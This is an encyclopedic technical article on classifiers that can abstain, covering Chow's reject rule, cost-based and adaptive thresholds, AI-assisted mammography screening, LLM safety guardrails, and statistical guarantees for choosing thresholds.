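# Classifiers that can decline to predict: fixed and adaptive thresholds, and the trade-off between safety and utility

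## What does it mean for a classifier to decline to predict?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a mammogram to "normal" or "suspicious". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when the case is doubtful. A classifier with a reject option can also abstain, or "reject" the input, and leave the case to a person, a slower program or a default rule. Usually the classifier computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The choice of threshold therefore determines how many cases the classifier handles and how many of those it gets wrong. The method goes back to machines that read printed characters in the 1950s, and it is now used in medical screening, engineering and the safety filters around large language models.

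Germany's breast-screening programme provides a large working example of a classifier that declines to predict. Two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms, most of which show no sign of cancer. Between July 2021 and February 2023, twelve screening sites used an AI system from the company Vara, whose models score each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported on 461,818 women screened at these sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The system tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It scored another 1.5% high enough to trigger an alert, which radiologists using the software saw only if they had first read the images as unsuspicious. It gave no prediction for the remaining 42% or so, which the radiologists read as they would have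 without it.

Radiologists still read every scan, so no woman's result rested on a "normal" tag alone. They confirmed 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations, about one in 5,800. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under standard reading without AI. However, the study was not randomized, and the calculation leaves out cancers that everyone missed. The error rate of a "normal" tag depends on which cancers one counts. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study of a similar system, the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations contained 1.8% of the cancers found by screening, but 34.5% of those that came to light between screening rounds. Radiologists had also passed the women in this second group.

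The basic argument for a reject option is that a classifier that is worse than a person overall can still be better on the cases where its score is most decisive. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a study funded by Vara, used past examinations to simulate a system that decided every case and one that left some to a radiologist. At two sites that had supplied no training data, the system alone found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, while a single radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. When the system decided only the cases with extreme scores and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points on cancers found and 1.0 on healthy women cleared.

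### The parts and their notation

Write *x* for an input and *y* for its true class. The rest of the vocabulary follows from these.

| Term | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | *h*(*x*) | The class that the classifier would give |
| Confidence score | *c*(*x*) | A number meant to be higher when *h*(*x*) is more likely to be correct |
| Threshold | *τ* | The cut-off on the score |
| Decision rule | *h*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, otherwise ∅ | Give the prediction or withhold it |
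| Coverage | *C*(*τ*) = accepted inputs ÷ all inputs | The share of inputs that get a prediction |
| Selective risk | *R*(*τ*) = errors among accepted inputs ÷ accepted inputs | The error rate where the classifier does predict |

Selective risk can use any measure of loss instead of a count of errors, which matters when some mistakes are worse than others. If the classifier accepts no inputs, the formula divides by zero. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) correctly leaves the risk undefined in that case, because a value of zero would make a classifier that never answers look perfect. *ShiftGuard* also reverses the direction of the scores, so a higher score means an error is more likely. Both conventions are common, and changing the sign of the scores converts one into the other.

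In Gogulapati's experiment, a neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. The score was entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With one threshold on that score, coverage was 84.82% and selective risk was 2.05%, or about 174 errors among the 8,482 accepted images and 534 among the 1,518 rejected ones. The threshold therefore rejected three quarters of the errors, but roughly two thirds of the predictions it withheld were correct. This trade-off is usual when a classifier abstains, and readers can see it only if coverage and selective risk are reported together.

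A classifier can use a score that isn't a probability to decide when to decline. With a single threshold, only the order of the scores matters, because rescaling them without changing their order and moving the threshold to match leaves the same inputs on each side. Calibration is a stronger requirement, under which 80% of the predictions scored 0.8 are correct. It matters when someone wants to read an expected loss or an error rate directly off the threshold.

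Each threshold yields one pair of rates, called an operating point. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. For filters that trade harm against usefulness, the equivalent is the safety-utility frontier, the set of operating points for which no available alternative is better on one axis without being worse on the other.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

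Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, distinguish two reasons to withhold a prediction.

In ambiguity rejection, the classifier declines to predict for inputs in a region where it cannot learn the correct relation between input and class. Sometimes the classes overlap there because the recorded features omit whatever would distinguish them. In other cases the model cannot represent the true boundary, just as a linear model cannot represent a curved one. More training data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

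In novelty rejection, a classifier declines to predict on inputs too unlike anything in its training data. Such inputs can come from a broken sensor, a slow change in the population, or an attacker who designs them to mislead the classifier. A prediction on one of these inputs may be right, but the training data give little reason to rely on it.

Distinguishing ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones matters in practice because a score that detects one kind can miss the other. Most modern classifiers learn only how to separate the classes, not which inputs are common, so they can be confident on an input that resembles nothing in their training data. Measures of distance from the training data can miss ambiguity, because an input can closely resemble that data and still fit two classes about equally well.

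Gogulapati tested whether adding a distance measure to ordinary confidence measures helps to find errors. Each score was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Entropy alone scored 0.923 and distance alone 0.822. Combining distance, entropy and the network's top probability scored 0.881, so adding distance made error detection worse. This is evidence against using this simple distance measure to detect ambiguous images. It doesn't show how well the measure would detect novel ones, because all the test images came from the same source as the training images.

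### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues call the component that accepts or withholds predictions the rejector, and they sort designs by its relation to the predictor.

A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor and shares no information with it. It works with any predictor, and it saves computation because the predictor never runs on rejected inputs. However, it cannot use the predictor's mistakes, so designers use it mostly to reject novel inputs.

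A dependent rejector runs after the predictor and uses its output. The decision rule in the table above has this form when the score comes from the predictor. Engineers can add such a rejector to an existing classifier and change the threshold later without retraining. The quality of the score limits how well the rejector works.

A classifier with an integrated rejector is a single model that outputs either a class or a rejection. One version learns two decision boundaries instead of one and rejects any case that falls between them. Another is a neural network with one output layer for predicting and one for rejecting. Training the two functions together can improve both, because the model doesn't have to fit cases it will reject. But this requires a specialized training method, and changing the rejection rate may require retraining the model, so plotting a full curve of operating points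 can take many training runs.

### Abstaining and blocking

Safety filters also apply thresholds to scores, but often to a different kind of score. A guardrail is a separate classifier that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. It computes a risk score, *r*(*x*), which is meant to be higher when the text or action is more likely to be harmful, and it blocks when *r*(*x*) reaches the threshold. When a guardrail blocks an input, it has classified the input as harmful and acted on that classification. This is not rejection in the sense used so far, although in everyday English we would say the guardrail "rejected" the input.

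When a filter blocks an input, it classifies the input as harmful, which can be wrong. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. Abstaining leaves the input unclassified, so it can't be wrong in this way, but it can delay the answer, take up a reviewer's time, or withhold an answer that would have been fine.

Suppose the risk score *r* is a probability of harm and there are only two classes. Confidence is then the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. The classifier confidently blocks a prompt with *r* = 0.97 and confidently passes one with *r* = 0.02, and its confidence is lowest at *r* = 0.5. A confidence threshold therefore makes it decline on scores in the middle of the scale, whereas a risk threshold separates out the scores at one end.

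*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026), a filter for prompts written in Bangla, tests separately for risk and uncertainty. Its classifier divides its probability among three labels: unsafe, safe, and safe but sensitive. If the unsafe label gets 0.43 or more, the filter refuses the prompt. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if its uncertainty, measured as one minus the highest probability, is 0.45 or more. It lets all other prompts through. For example, a prompt scored 0.20 unsafe, 0.50 safe and 0.30 sensitive goes to review because its highest probability is only 0.50, even though the two most likely labels are both harmless. A prompt scored 0.45 unsafe, 0.40 safe and 0.15 sensitive is even less certain, but the filter refuses it because the test for risk comes first.

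More often, designers build the same three outcomes from one risk score with two thresholds. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested such a gate in front of a small language model. The risk score came from Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies. The gate sent prompts scoring below 0.30 straight to the language model and blocked those scoring 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, the language model wrote a response, and Jev then scored that response without the prompt. The user received the response only if this second score was below 0.50.

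This gate decides on requests in its outer bands and abstains on those in the middle band, where it waits for evidence from the response instead of judging the request by its wording. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, but the response scored 0.03, so the user got an answer that a single cut-off at 0.50 would have stopped. Checking the response can also let through requests that the benchmark labels unsafe. "Where can I find people to shoot?" is one of these, and it scored 0.78 as a prompt, but the response scored 0.01 and went through. The response to an alarming request can be harmless, and whether letting it through counts as a miss depends on whether the filter is meant to stop bad requests or bad answers.

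The German mammography system uses the same three-way split, and radiologists read the middle group. Both that system and Cognetti and Krishnamachari's gate have a further step for uncertain cases. Without one, the middle group ends up being treated like one of the other two. Hassan and Hossain's experiments had no human reviewer, and a prompt marked for review got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, just as a refused prompt did, which made the filter's abstentions hard for the user to tell from blocks.

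### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is a single cut-off on a score, set before use and applied to every input. A system can use fixed thresholds however many outcomes it has. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The guardrail has one threshold for holding an agent and another for blocking it, each on its own score. Its designers set both on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples held back from training for this purpose, and did not change them afterwards.

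An adaptive threshold depends on something. The main possibilities are:

- **The class.** *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that handle text and images, has a separate cut-off for each category of harm. In one version, the cut-offs for text prompts run from 10% to 87% within the cybersecurity categories alone. They also differ between a user's prompt and the model's response.
- **The group.** A screening programme could use one cut-off for women with dense breast tissue and another for everyone else.
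- **The input.** The cut-off can vary with the region of the data in which an input falls, for example where the score is known to be less reliable.
- **The deployment.** Hassan and Hossain keep a second setting, with the cut-off for refusal lowered from 0.43 to 0.35, for uses where catching unsafe prompts matters more.
- **Time.** Operators can move the cut-off as the incoming cases change, or when a new model produces scores on a different scale. Vara updated its models three times during the German study.

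*PGuard*'s thresholds are adaptive only because they differ from one category to the next. They come from calibration beforehand, so an adaptive threshold in this sense need not change while the system is running.

Hendrickx and colleagues give simplicity and transparency as the advantages of a single threshold. Using one assumes that a given score means the same thing everywhere. If a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to 95% accuracy on one class and 70% on another, a shared threshold lets through far more errors from the second. Separate thresholds can correct for this, and can also account for some mistakes being more serious than others. But each threshold needs its own labelled examples, and rare classes have few.

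Accepting an input when *c*(*x*) ≥ *τ*(*x*) is the same as accepting it when *c*(*x*) − *τ*(*x*) ≥ 0, which is a fixed threshold of zero on an adjusted score. So engineers choosing between fixed and adaptive thresholds are largely choosing whether to correct the score or the threshold.

### Origin in character recognition

VisionBib, an online computer-vision bibliography, credits C. K. Chow with introducing rejection into classification (*25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*). Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, some of which were hard to identify because of worn print and noise in the equipment. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) used statistical decision theory to weight the consequences of each possible decision and choose the rule with the lowest expected loss. The paper also considered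 minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Since the rejection rate is one minus coverage, this amounts to minimising selective risk at a fixed coverage. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule, which relies on knowing the true probability of each class.

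## When is one fixed threshold the best rule?

If a designer knows the true probability of each class for every input, and the penalties for each kind of mistake and for rejection are constant, no rule does better than a single fixed threshold on the prediction's expected loss. Chow's 1970 rule covers the simplest case, in which all mistakes have the same penalty. The 1957 paper had already considered the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Later work extended the 1970 rule to mistakes with different penalties, and to operators who cannot set a penalty for rejection and instead cap the error rate among accepted inputs.

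### Chow's rule

Let a correct prediction cost 0, a wrong prediction 1 and a rejection *d*. For an input *x*, write *p*(*k* | *x*) for the true probability that *x* belongs to class *k*. A classifier that predicts class *k* is wrong with probability 1 − *p*(*k* | *x*). Since a mistake costs 1, this is also the expected cost of the prediction. The cheapest prediction is therefore the most probable class, and its expected cost is

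*m*(*x*) = 1 − (largest class probability for *x*).

Rejecting the input costs *d*, whatever its true class. So the classifier should predict when *m*(*x*) ≤ *d*, or equivalently when

largest class probability ≥ 1 − *d*,

and reject otherwise. If the two sides are equal, both options cost the same. The decision on one input does not change the cost of any other, so choosing the cheaper option for each input separately also gives the lowest average cost.

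For example, suppose *d* = 0.1 and a worn printed character is an "O" with probability 0.85, a "Q" with probability 0.10 and a "C" with probability 0.05. Predicting "O" has an expected loss of 0.15 and rejecting has a loss of 0.10, so the machine should reject. If the probability of "O" were 0.93, it should predict "O".

The value of *d* depends only on the relative costs of the three outcomes. If a correct prediction costs *w*<sub>c</sub>, a rejection *w*<sub>r</sub> and a mistake *w*<sub>e</sub>, then *d* = (*w*<sub>r</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>) ÷ (*w*<sub>e</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>). For example, if a correct prediction costs nothing, a rejection leads to a €5 review and a mistake costs €50, *d* is 0.1. In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) also interpret *d* as the highest chance of error that the user will tolerate on a single input.

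If *d* is 1 − 1/*K* or higher, where *K* is the number of classes, the classifier never rejects, because its largest class probability is always at least 1/*K*. This limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. When *d* = 0, rejecting everything is optimal. In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, a paper on discarding measurement results in quantum physics, Combes and Ferrie (2015) point out that there would then be no reason to run the experiment.

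### Why each further rejection removes fewer errors

Suppose the classifier accepts every input with *m*(*x*) ≤ *t*, where the threshold *t* can vary. Let *E*(*t*) be the share of all inputs that it accepts and gets wrong, and let *R*(*t*) be the share it rejects. Here *R* means the reject rate, as is usual in work that follows Chow, and not selective risk, which is *E* ÷ (1 − *R*).

Lower the threshold very slightly. The only inputs affected are those with an error probability of almost exactly *t*, which the classifier used to accept and now rejects. If they make up a share *q* of all inputs, the reject rate rises by *q*. A fraction *t* of those predictions would have been wrong, so the error rate falls by *tq*. In the limit of very small changes,

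*dE* = −*t* *dR*.

On a plot of errors against rejections, the slope at each point is therefore −*t*. Rejecting more inputs requires a lower *t*, so the curve flattens as it falls, which makes it convex. The classifier rejects its most doubtful inputs first, so each later rejection removes fewer errors.

The same shape follows from choosing randomly between two thresholds. An operator can toss a weighted coin for each input to decide which threshold to use, and adjusting the weight gives, on average, any point on the straight line between the two operating points. The best achievable curve therefore cannot rise above that line, because the coin toss would then beat it.

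Rejecting more inputs brings quickly diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that the error probability *m*(*x*) is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Then *R*(*t*) = 1 − 2*t* and *E*(*t*) = *t*², and a classifier that answers everything is wrong 25% of the time. Rejecting the worst 10% of inputs lowers the error rate by 4.75 percentage points, to 20.25%. Raising the reject rate from 80% to 90% lowers it by only 0.75 points, from 1% to 0.25%.

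Adding up the small changes gives the error rate at any threshold, and with it the total cost at *t* = *d*:

*E*(*d*) + *d* *R*(*d*) = ∫₀<sup>*d*</sup> *R*(*s*) *ds*.

Combes and Ferrie attribute this result to Chow's 1970 paper and illustrate it with a device that must identify which of two similar quantum states it has received. Without rejection, the device is wrong about 31% of the time. With a rejection cost of 0.3, the best strategy rejects 72.4% of cases and gets 4.3% of all cases wrong, for a total cost of 0.0428 + 0.3 × 0.724 ≈ 0.26. The area under the reject-rate curve up to 0.3 equals this total cost.

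The slope also shows when to stop lowering the threshold, which is when the next rejection would remove only *d* errors on average. This depends on the inputs nearest the threshold, so the average over all rejections can be misleading. In Gogulapati's image experiment, 1,518 rejections removed 534 errors, an average of 0.35 each. The last few rejections may still not have been worthwhile if *d* is 0.3, because the images nearest the threshold were probably misclassified less often than the other rejected images.

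Under Chow's rule, every rejected input has an error probability above *d*, so the error rate without rejection must be at least *d* × *R*(*d*). Hellman and Raviv (1970) used this inequality in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* to put an upper limit on the reject rate. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time when it answers everything, the best rule for *d* = 0.1 can reject at most half of the inputs.

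All of these relations assume that the scores are true probabilities. The error rate can then be calculated without labelled examples, because counting rejections needs only the scores. If the classifier is overconfident, the calculated error rate will be too low. Labelled data can reveal this, because if the slope of the measured curve at threshold *t* is not −*t*, the scores are not true error probabilities. With true probabilities, the plot of *E* against *R* is convex. Selective risk also never rises as coverage falls, but the plot of selective risk against coverage can curve upward or downward.

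### When mistakes have different costs

A safety filter usually has more to lose from a miss than from a false alarm. Suppose a missed harmful case costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.5, and let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful. The three options have these expected costs:

- labelling the case "safe" costs 10*p*;
- labelling it "harmful" costs 1 − *p*;
- rejecting it costs 0.5.

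Predicting "safe" has a lower expected loss than rejecting when 10*p* < 0.5, which means *p* < 0.05. Predicting "harmful" has a lower expected loss than rejecting when 1 − *p* < 0.5, which means *p* > 0.5. The filter should reject when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.5.

Without a reject option, the filter would switch from "safe" to "harmful" where 10*p* = 1 − *p*, at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09. Most of the rejection band lies above that point, where the filter would have blocked if it couldn't abstain.

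These losses also change which cases count as doubtful. A case with *p* = 0.06 is 94% likely to be safe, but the filter should reject it because a miss carries such a high loss. It should label a case with *p* = 0.55 "harmful" even though the label will be wrong 45% of the time. No single threshold on the largest class probability can produce both decisions, but a single threshold on expected loss can. The best label has an expected loss of 0.6 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, and the filter rejects a case when this loss exceeds 0.5. This fixed threshold on loss is equivalent to two fixed cut-offs on probability.

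In general, if a miss costs *a* and a false alarm costs *b*, the lower cut-off is *d*/*a* and the upper one is 1 − *d*/*b*. As rejection gets more expensive, they move towards each other and meet when

*d* = *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

When the penalty for declining to predict reaches a certain limit, the rejection band vanishes and the filter should label every case. If the penalties for the two kinds of error are 10 and 1, the limit is 10/11, or about 0.91. If both are 1, it is 0.5, as in Chow's two-class rule.

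| Cost of a rejection | "Safe" below | "Harmful" above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.91 or more | 0.091 | 0.091 (no rejection) |

The same formulas can be used in reverse to find the costs that would justify a given pair of cut-offs. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's gate passed prompts that scored below 0.30 and blocked those that scored 0.90 or more. If the scores were true probabilities and every prompt in between cost the same to check, those cut-offs would be best for someone who thought a false block was three times as bad as a miss. Few people who install a safety filter would choose that ratio deliberately, which is a good reason to write down the costs before choosing the cut-offs.

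A classifier's score is often not a probability. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, showed how to set the two thresholds anyway when there are two classes. The method uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases that a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. The curve's slope at a given score is how common that score is among positive cases divided by how common it is among negative ones. The costs and the frequency of each class determine a slope for each threshold, and the designer finds the points on the curve with those slopes. In the filter example, if harmful and harmless cases are equally common, the slopes are 0.053 for the lower threshold and 1 for the upper one, which are the odds that correspond to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5.

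Tortorella tested the method on a small neural network that predicted diabetes from the medical records of 768 women. Rejection improved the result in only three of seven combinations of rewards and penalties. In the other four, the rewards for correct answers were large relative to the penalties for mistakes. Rejecting a case gave up the reward and added its own penalty, so it was never the best option.

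Rejection became more useful as the penalties for mistakes increased. When the penalty was 100 for a missed case and 50 for a false alarm, the network rejected scores between 0.20 and 0.25, which covered 15% of the women with diabetes and 18% of those without. When both penalties were four times as high, it rejected scores from 0.10 to 0.90, which covered 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without. The average result per case was better with rejection than without it in all three settings (for example, 16.1 against 9.2 in the first). These percentages are rough because the test set was only part of the about 150 records not used for training.

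Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, connected Tortorella's ROC method with a general form of Chow's rule. The two are equivalent in theory, but according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the ROC method has done better on real data. This is likely because it measures how often each score occurs with each class, whereas Chow's rule assumes the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

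### A price, a cap or a floor

Sometimes nobody can say how much worse a mistake is than a rejection. A mistake might mean a missed tumour, for example, while a rejection takes up ten minutes of a radiologist's time. An operator may find it easier to set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases that the classifier must handle. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as weighing mistakes against rejections directly.

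| Formulation | What the operator sets | What the rule optimises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | A price *d* on each rejection | Lowest total cost | *d* = 0.10 |
| Bounded improvement | A cap on selective risk | Highest coverage | Risk at most 5% |
| Bounded abstention | A floor on coverage | Lowest selective risk | Coverage at least 20% |

The examples in the last column use the case above, where error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. All three produce the same classifier, which accepts an input when its error probability is at most 0.10.

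The first step of the proof is to show that an optimal rule can always use the Bayes classifier, which gives each input the prediction with the lowest expected loss. If any rule accepts the same inputs as before but switches to these predictions, its coverage stays the same and its expected loss on accepted inputs cannot rise.

The remaining choice is which inputs to accept. Franc and colleagues define the conditional risk *r*(*x*) as the expected loss of the prediction on input *x*. It equals *m*(*x*) when every mistake has a loss of 1, and the smaller of 10*p* and 1 − *p* in the filter example. If rejection has a fixed loss *d*, the best rule is to accept *x* when *r*(*x*) is below *d*, by the same argument as Chow's.

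Suppose a classifier must meet a minimum coverage, the fraction of inputs it accepts. If a rule rejects some inputs and accepts equally many with higher conditional risk, swapping the two groups lowers the loss without changing coverage. The best rule therefore accepts inputs in order of increasing risk until it reaches the minimum coverage, and the risk at which it stops is the threshold.

If selective risk is capped at *λ*, the average of *r*(*x*) − *λ* over the accepted inputs must be at most zero. Inputs with a risk below *λ* should all be accepted, because they allow more inputs with a risk above *λ* to be accepted too. To accept as many inputs as possible, the rule then adds the remaining inputs in order of increasing risk until the average reaches zero, so it is again a threshold on conditional risk.

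The threshold is usually higher than the cap on selective risk. In the evenly spread case, a 5% cap leads to a 10% threshold, because inputs with an error probability below 5% offset those between 5% and 10%. An operator who wants every prediction to have at most a 5% chance of error needs a 5% threshold, which would halve coverage to 10% and lower selective risk to 2.5%.

The rule sometimes has to randomise at the threshold. Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into three groups: 40% have a risk of 0.01, 40% a risk of 0.10 and 20% a risk of 0.30. A plain threshold can accept the first group alone, for 40% coverage and a selective risk of 1%, or the first two, for 80% coverage and a selective risk of 5.5%. If the operator requires at least 60% coverage, the best rule accepts all of the first group and a randomly chosen half of the second, for a selective risk of 4%. Capping selective risk at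 4% gives the same rule.

When each rejection incurs a fixed loss, randomising is never necessary. If that loss is 0.10, predicting and rejecting have the same expected loss for everyone in the second group, so either decision is optimal for each of them. When conditional risk varies continuously, almost no input falls exactly on the threshold, so randomising is unnecessary in all three formulations.

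Because the solutions have the same form, an operator can convert a cap or a floor into a penalty per rejection. *EERO* (2024), which describes a method for classifying within a limited computing budget, does this for a fixed reject rate. The derivation adds a penalty to the error rate for each rejection and adjusts the penalty until the classifier rejects the required share of inputs. The result is a threshold on the largest class probability, and the final penalty is the one that the fixed reject rate implies. This penalty is useful even to an operator who prefers to set a floor. If a staffing limit implies that a rejection is as bad as 0.4 of a mistake, for instance, hiring another reviewer may be worthwhile.

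### What the result assumes

The equivalence theorem assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, but this assumption is partly unnecessary. Franc and colleagues show that any score works if it ranks inputs in the same order as conditional risk. With a cap or a floor, the designer can tune the threshold on labelled data, and later work has combined this tuning with finite-sample guarantees. However, setting the threshold equal to *d*, the penalty for declining, requires calibrated probabilities.

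In practice, a classifier's probabilities can even rank inputs in the wrong order. Franc and colleagues compared the largest class probability from logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, with a score that they trained to rank inputs by expected loss. They measured selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The trained score did better on 9 of 11 datasets, though often by little, and on one of the other two its average risk was more than twice as high. It also had an advantage because they trained it on labelled examples that the classifier had not used. The results suggest that the largest class probability is a reasonable default, but that a designer with spare labelled data can often improve on it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that errors in the probabilities can also make separate thresholds for each class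 better than Chow's single threshold.

A fixed threshold on conditional risk can correspond to a varying threshold on another score. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) rewrites Chow's rule in terms of the distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones. The best threshold on that distance varies from input to input because the expected loss also includes the uncertainty that would remain if the model were perfect, which differs between inputs.

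Costs must also be constant. If rejecting some inputs costs more than rejecting others, the same derivation gives a threshold *d*(*x*) that varies with the input. The cost of each rejection can also rise as rejections increase. When reviewers fall behind, each new case delays everyone already waiting, so a rule based on the cost of one review in a quiet week will send them too many cases. A minimum coverage requirement is better for a team with fixed capacity because it directly limits the queue.

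Finally, the distribution of inputs must not change. The three formulations lead to the same rule only for a given mix of inputs, and they respond differently when the mix shifts. In the three-group example, with a penalty of 0.20 per rejection, the classifier accepts the first two groups, giving 80% coverage and a selective risk of 5.5%. Suppose the easy group shrinks from 40% to 20% of inputs and the hard group grows from 20% to 40%, while the risk within each group stays the same. The threshold of 0.20 is still optimal for that penalty, but coverage falls to 60% and selective risk rises to 7%.

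An operator who promised a selective risk of at most 5.5% must now reject more inputs, and should accept only half of the middle group. An operator who promised 80% coverage must reject fewer, and should accept half of the hard group as well. The same change in the inputs therefore moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. This is why using a price is the most stable way to set a threshold, if someone can state the price and the probabilities remain accurate.

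If the relation between inputs and classes changes, the old probabilities are wrong and a threshold based on them can fail under all three formulations. Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem, because conditional risk describes only the kind of data that the classifier was built for. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa allow for such inputs and find that the best rule combines conditional risk with a second score, so a threshold on conditional risk alone is no longer enough. On a plot of the two scores, a straight line separates the inputs to accept from those to reject.

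### Learning the rule directly

Chow's rule uses very little of the information in the class probabilities. With two classes and *d* = 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A designer can therefore train a model to make the three-way decision without estimating the probabilities accurately everywhere.

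Bartlett and Wegkamp did this for two classes. Their model outputs a number *f*(*x*), rejects when it is close to zero, and otherwise predicts the class given by its sign. Minimising the average cost directly is hard because the cost jumps as *f*(*x*) changes. They replaced it with a convex loss made of straight lines, which standard optimisation software can minimise. The loss is steeper for outputs on the wrong side of zero, by a factor of (1 − *d*)/*d*, or nine when *d* = 0.1. They proved that the function with the lowest expected loss is Chow's rule, with the value +1 or −1 where the classifier should predict and 0 where it should reject. If the model rejects when *f*(*x*) is between −½ and ½, its excess cost over Chow's rule is at most 2*d* times its excess on the convex loss. So a model close to the minimum of the convex loss is also close to the best possible cost. Learning is faster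 when few inputs have a class probability near *d* or 1 − *d*, where a small error would change the decision.

In *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (2008), Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues developed a related loss that concentrates on estimating probabilities near the two cut-offs, and extended the approach to unequal costs. Franc and colleagues note that both methods share the main drawback of integrated rejectors, which is that the model must be retrained when the rejection cost changes.

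## How is a fixed threshold chosen from data, and what can be guaranteed?

Designers rarely know the true probability of each class, so they choose the threshold from examples. Simple methods aim at a target without guaranteeing it. With enough labelled examples, a designer can get a guarantee that holds for any classifier, even one with poor scores, provided the examples come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will handle later. The guarantee usually requires a stricter threshold, which lowers coverage.

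### Simple recipes

Coverage is the easiest target to meet because it needs no labels. To answer 80% of inputs, a designer can score 1,000 typical inputs and set the threshold just above the 200th lowest score. Coverage on new inputs will usually be within two or three percentage points of 80%, but this method does not limit errors.

To choose a threshold for a target error rate, the designer needs a labelled calibration set. They sort its examples by confidence, accept them from the highest score down, and track the share of accepted examples that the classifier got wrong. The threshold is the lowest score at which that share is still within the target.

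Designers of filters that only block or pass often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × (harmful cases blocked) ÷ (all harmful cases + all blocked cases).

F1 is high when the filter blocks most harmful cases and little else. Blocking one more case that has probability *p* of being harmful adds, on average, 2*p* to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. If the filter's scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is half the best F1. A filter whose best F1 is 0.8 should block cases that score above 0.4, and a weaker one whose best F1 is 0.5 should block those above 0.25.

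The F1 threshold thus depends on how good the filter is and how common harmful cases are, but not on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 0.4 is right for someone who thinks a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false block, and 0.25 is right for someone who thinks it is three times as bad. That ratio shouldn't change because the filter got worse, so F1 is a poor way to set a threshold when anyone can state the ratio.

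### Why a threshold that just meets its target often misses it later

Suppose the true error rate at some threshold is 7%, and the calibration set contains 100 cases above it. There is a 29% chance that the classifier gets five or fewer of them wrong, in which case the threshold appears to meet a 5% target. Searching for the best threshold makes this problem worse, because the search compares many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, which tends to be one where the sample happens to contain few errors.

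Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured how often this happens. They tested models that make decisions inside software, such as where to send a customer's request. In one task, the models sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 150 types. For each model, Rafe and Das chose a threshold that met a 5% error target on some of the requests and applied it to others. Of the thirteen set-ups that accepted any requests, seven had error rates above 5%.

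Thresholds set right at the target can be expected to miss it in about half the cases, as they did here. Most misses were small, with error rates between 5.1% and 5.3%. The exception was a model that accepted only 2% of requests and got 9.1% of those wrong. This method may be good enough for an operator who can tolerate small overshoots, but one who has promised a limit needs a margin for sampling error.

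### The exact binomial bound

The size of that margin follows from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in a fixed number of independent cases. Let *λ* be the cap on selective risk, *n* the number of accepted calibration cases and *k* the number of errors among them. Let *δ* be the chance of a false certificate that the operator will tolerate. If the designer fixed the threshold before looking at these cases, they can certify an error rate of at most *λ* when

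P(Bin(*n*, *λ*) ≤ *k*) ≤ *δ*.

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly *λ*. This probability would be even lower if the true rate were higher. A classifier whose true error rate exceeds *λ* therefore passes with probability at most *δ* over random draws of the calibration set. This is called a high-probability guarantee. Clopper and Pearson published the underlying bound in 1934.

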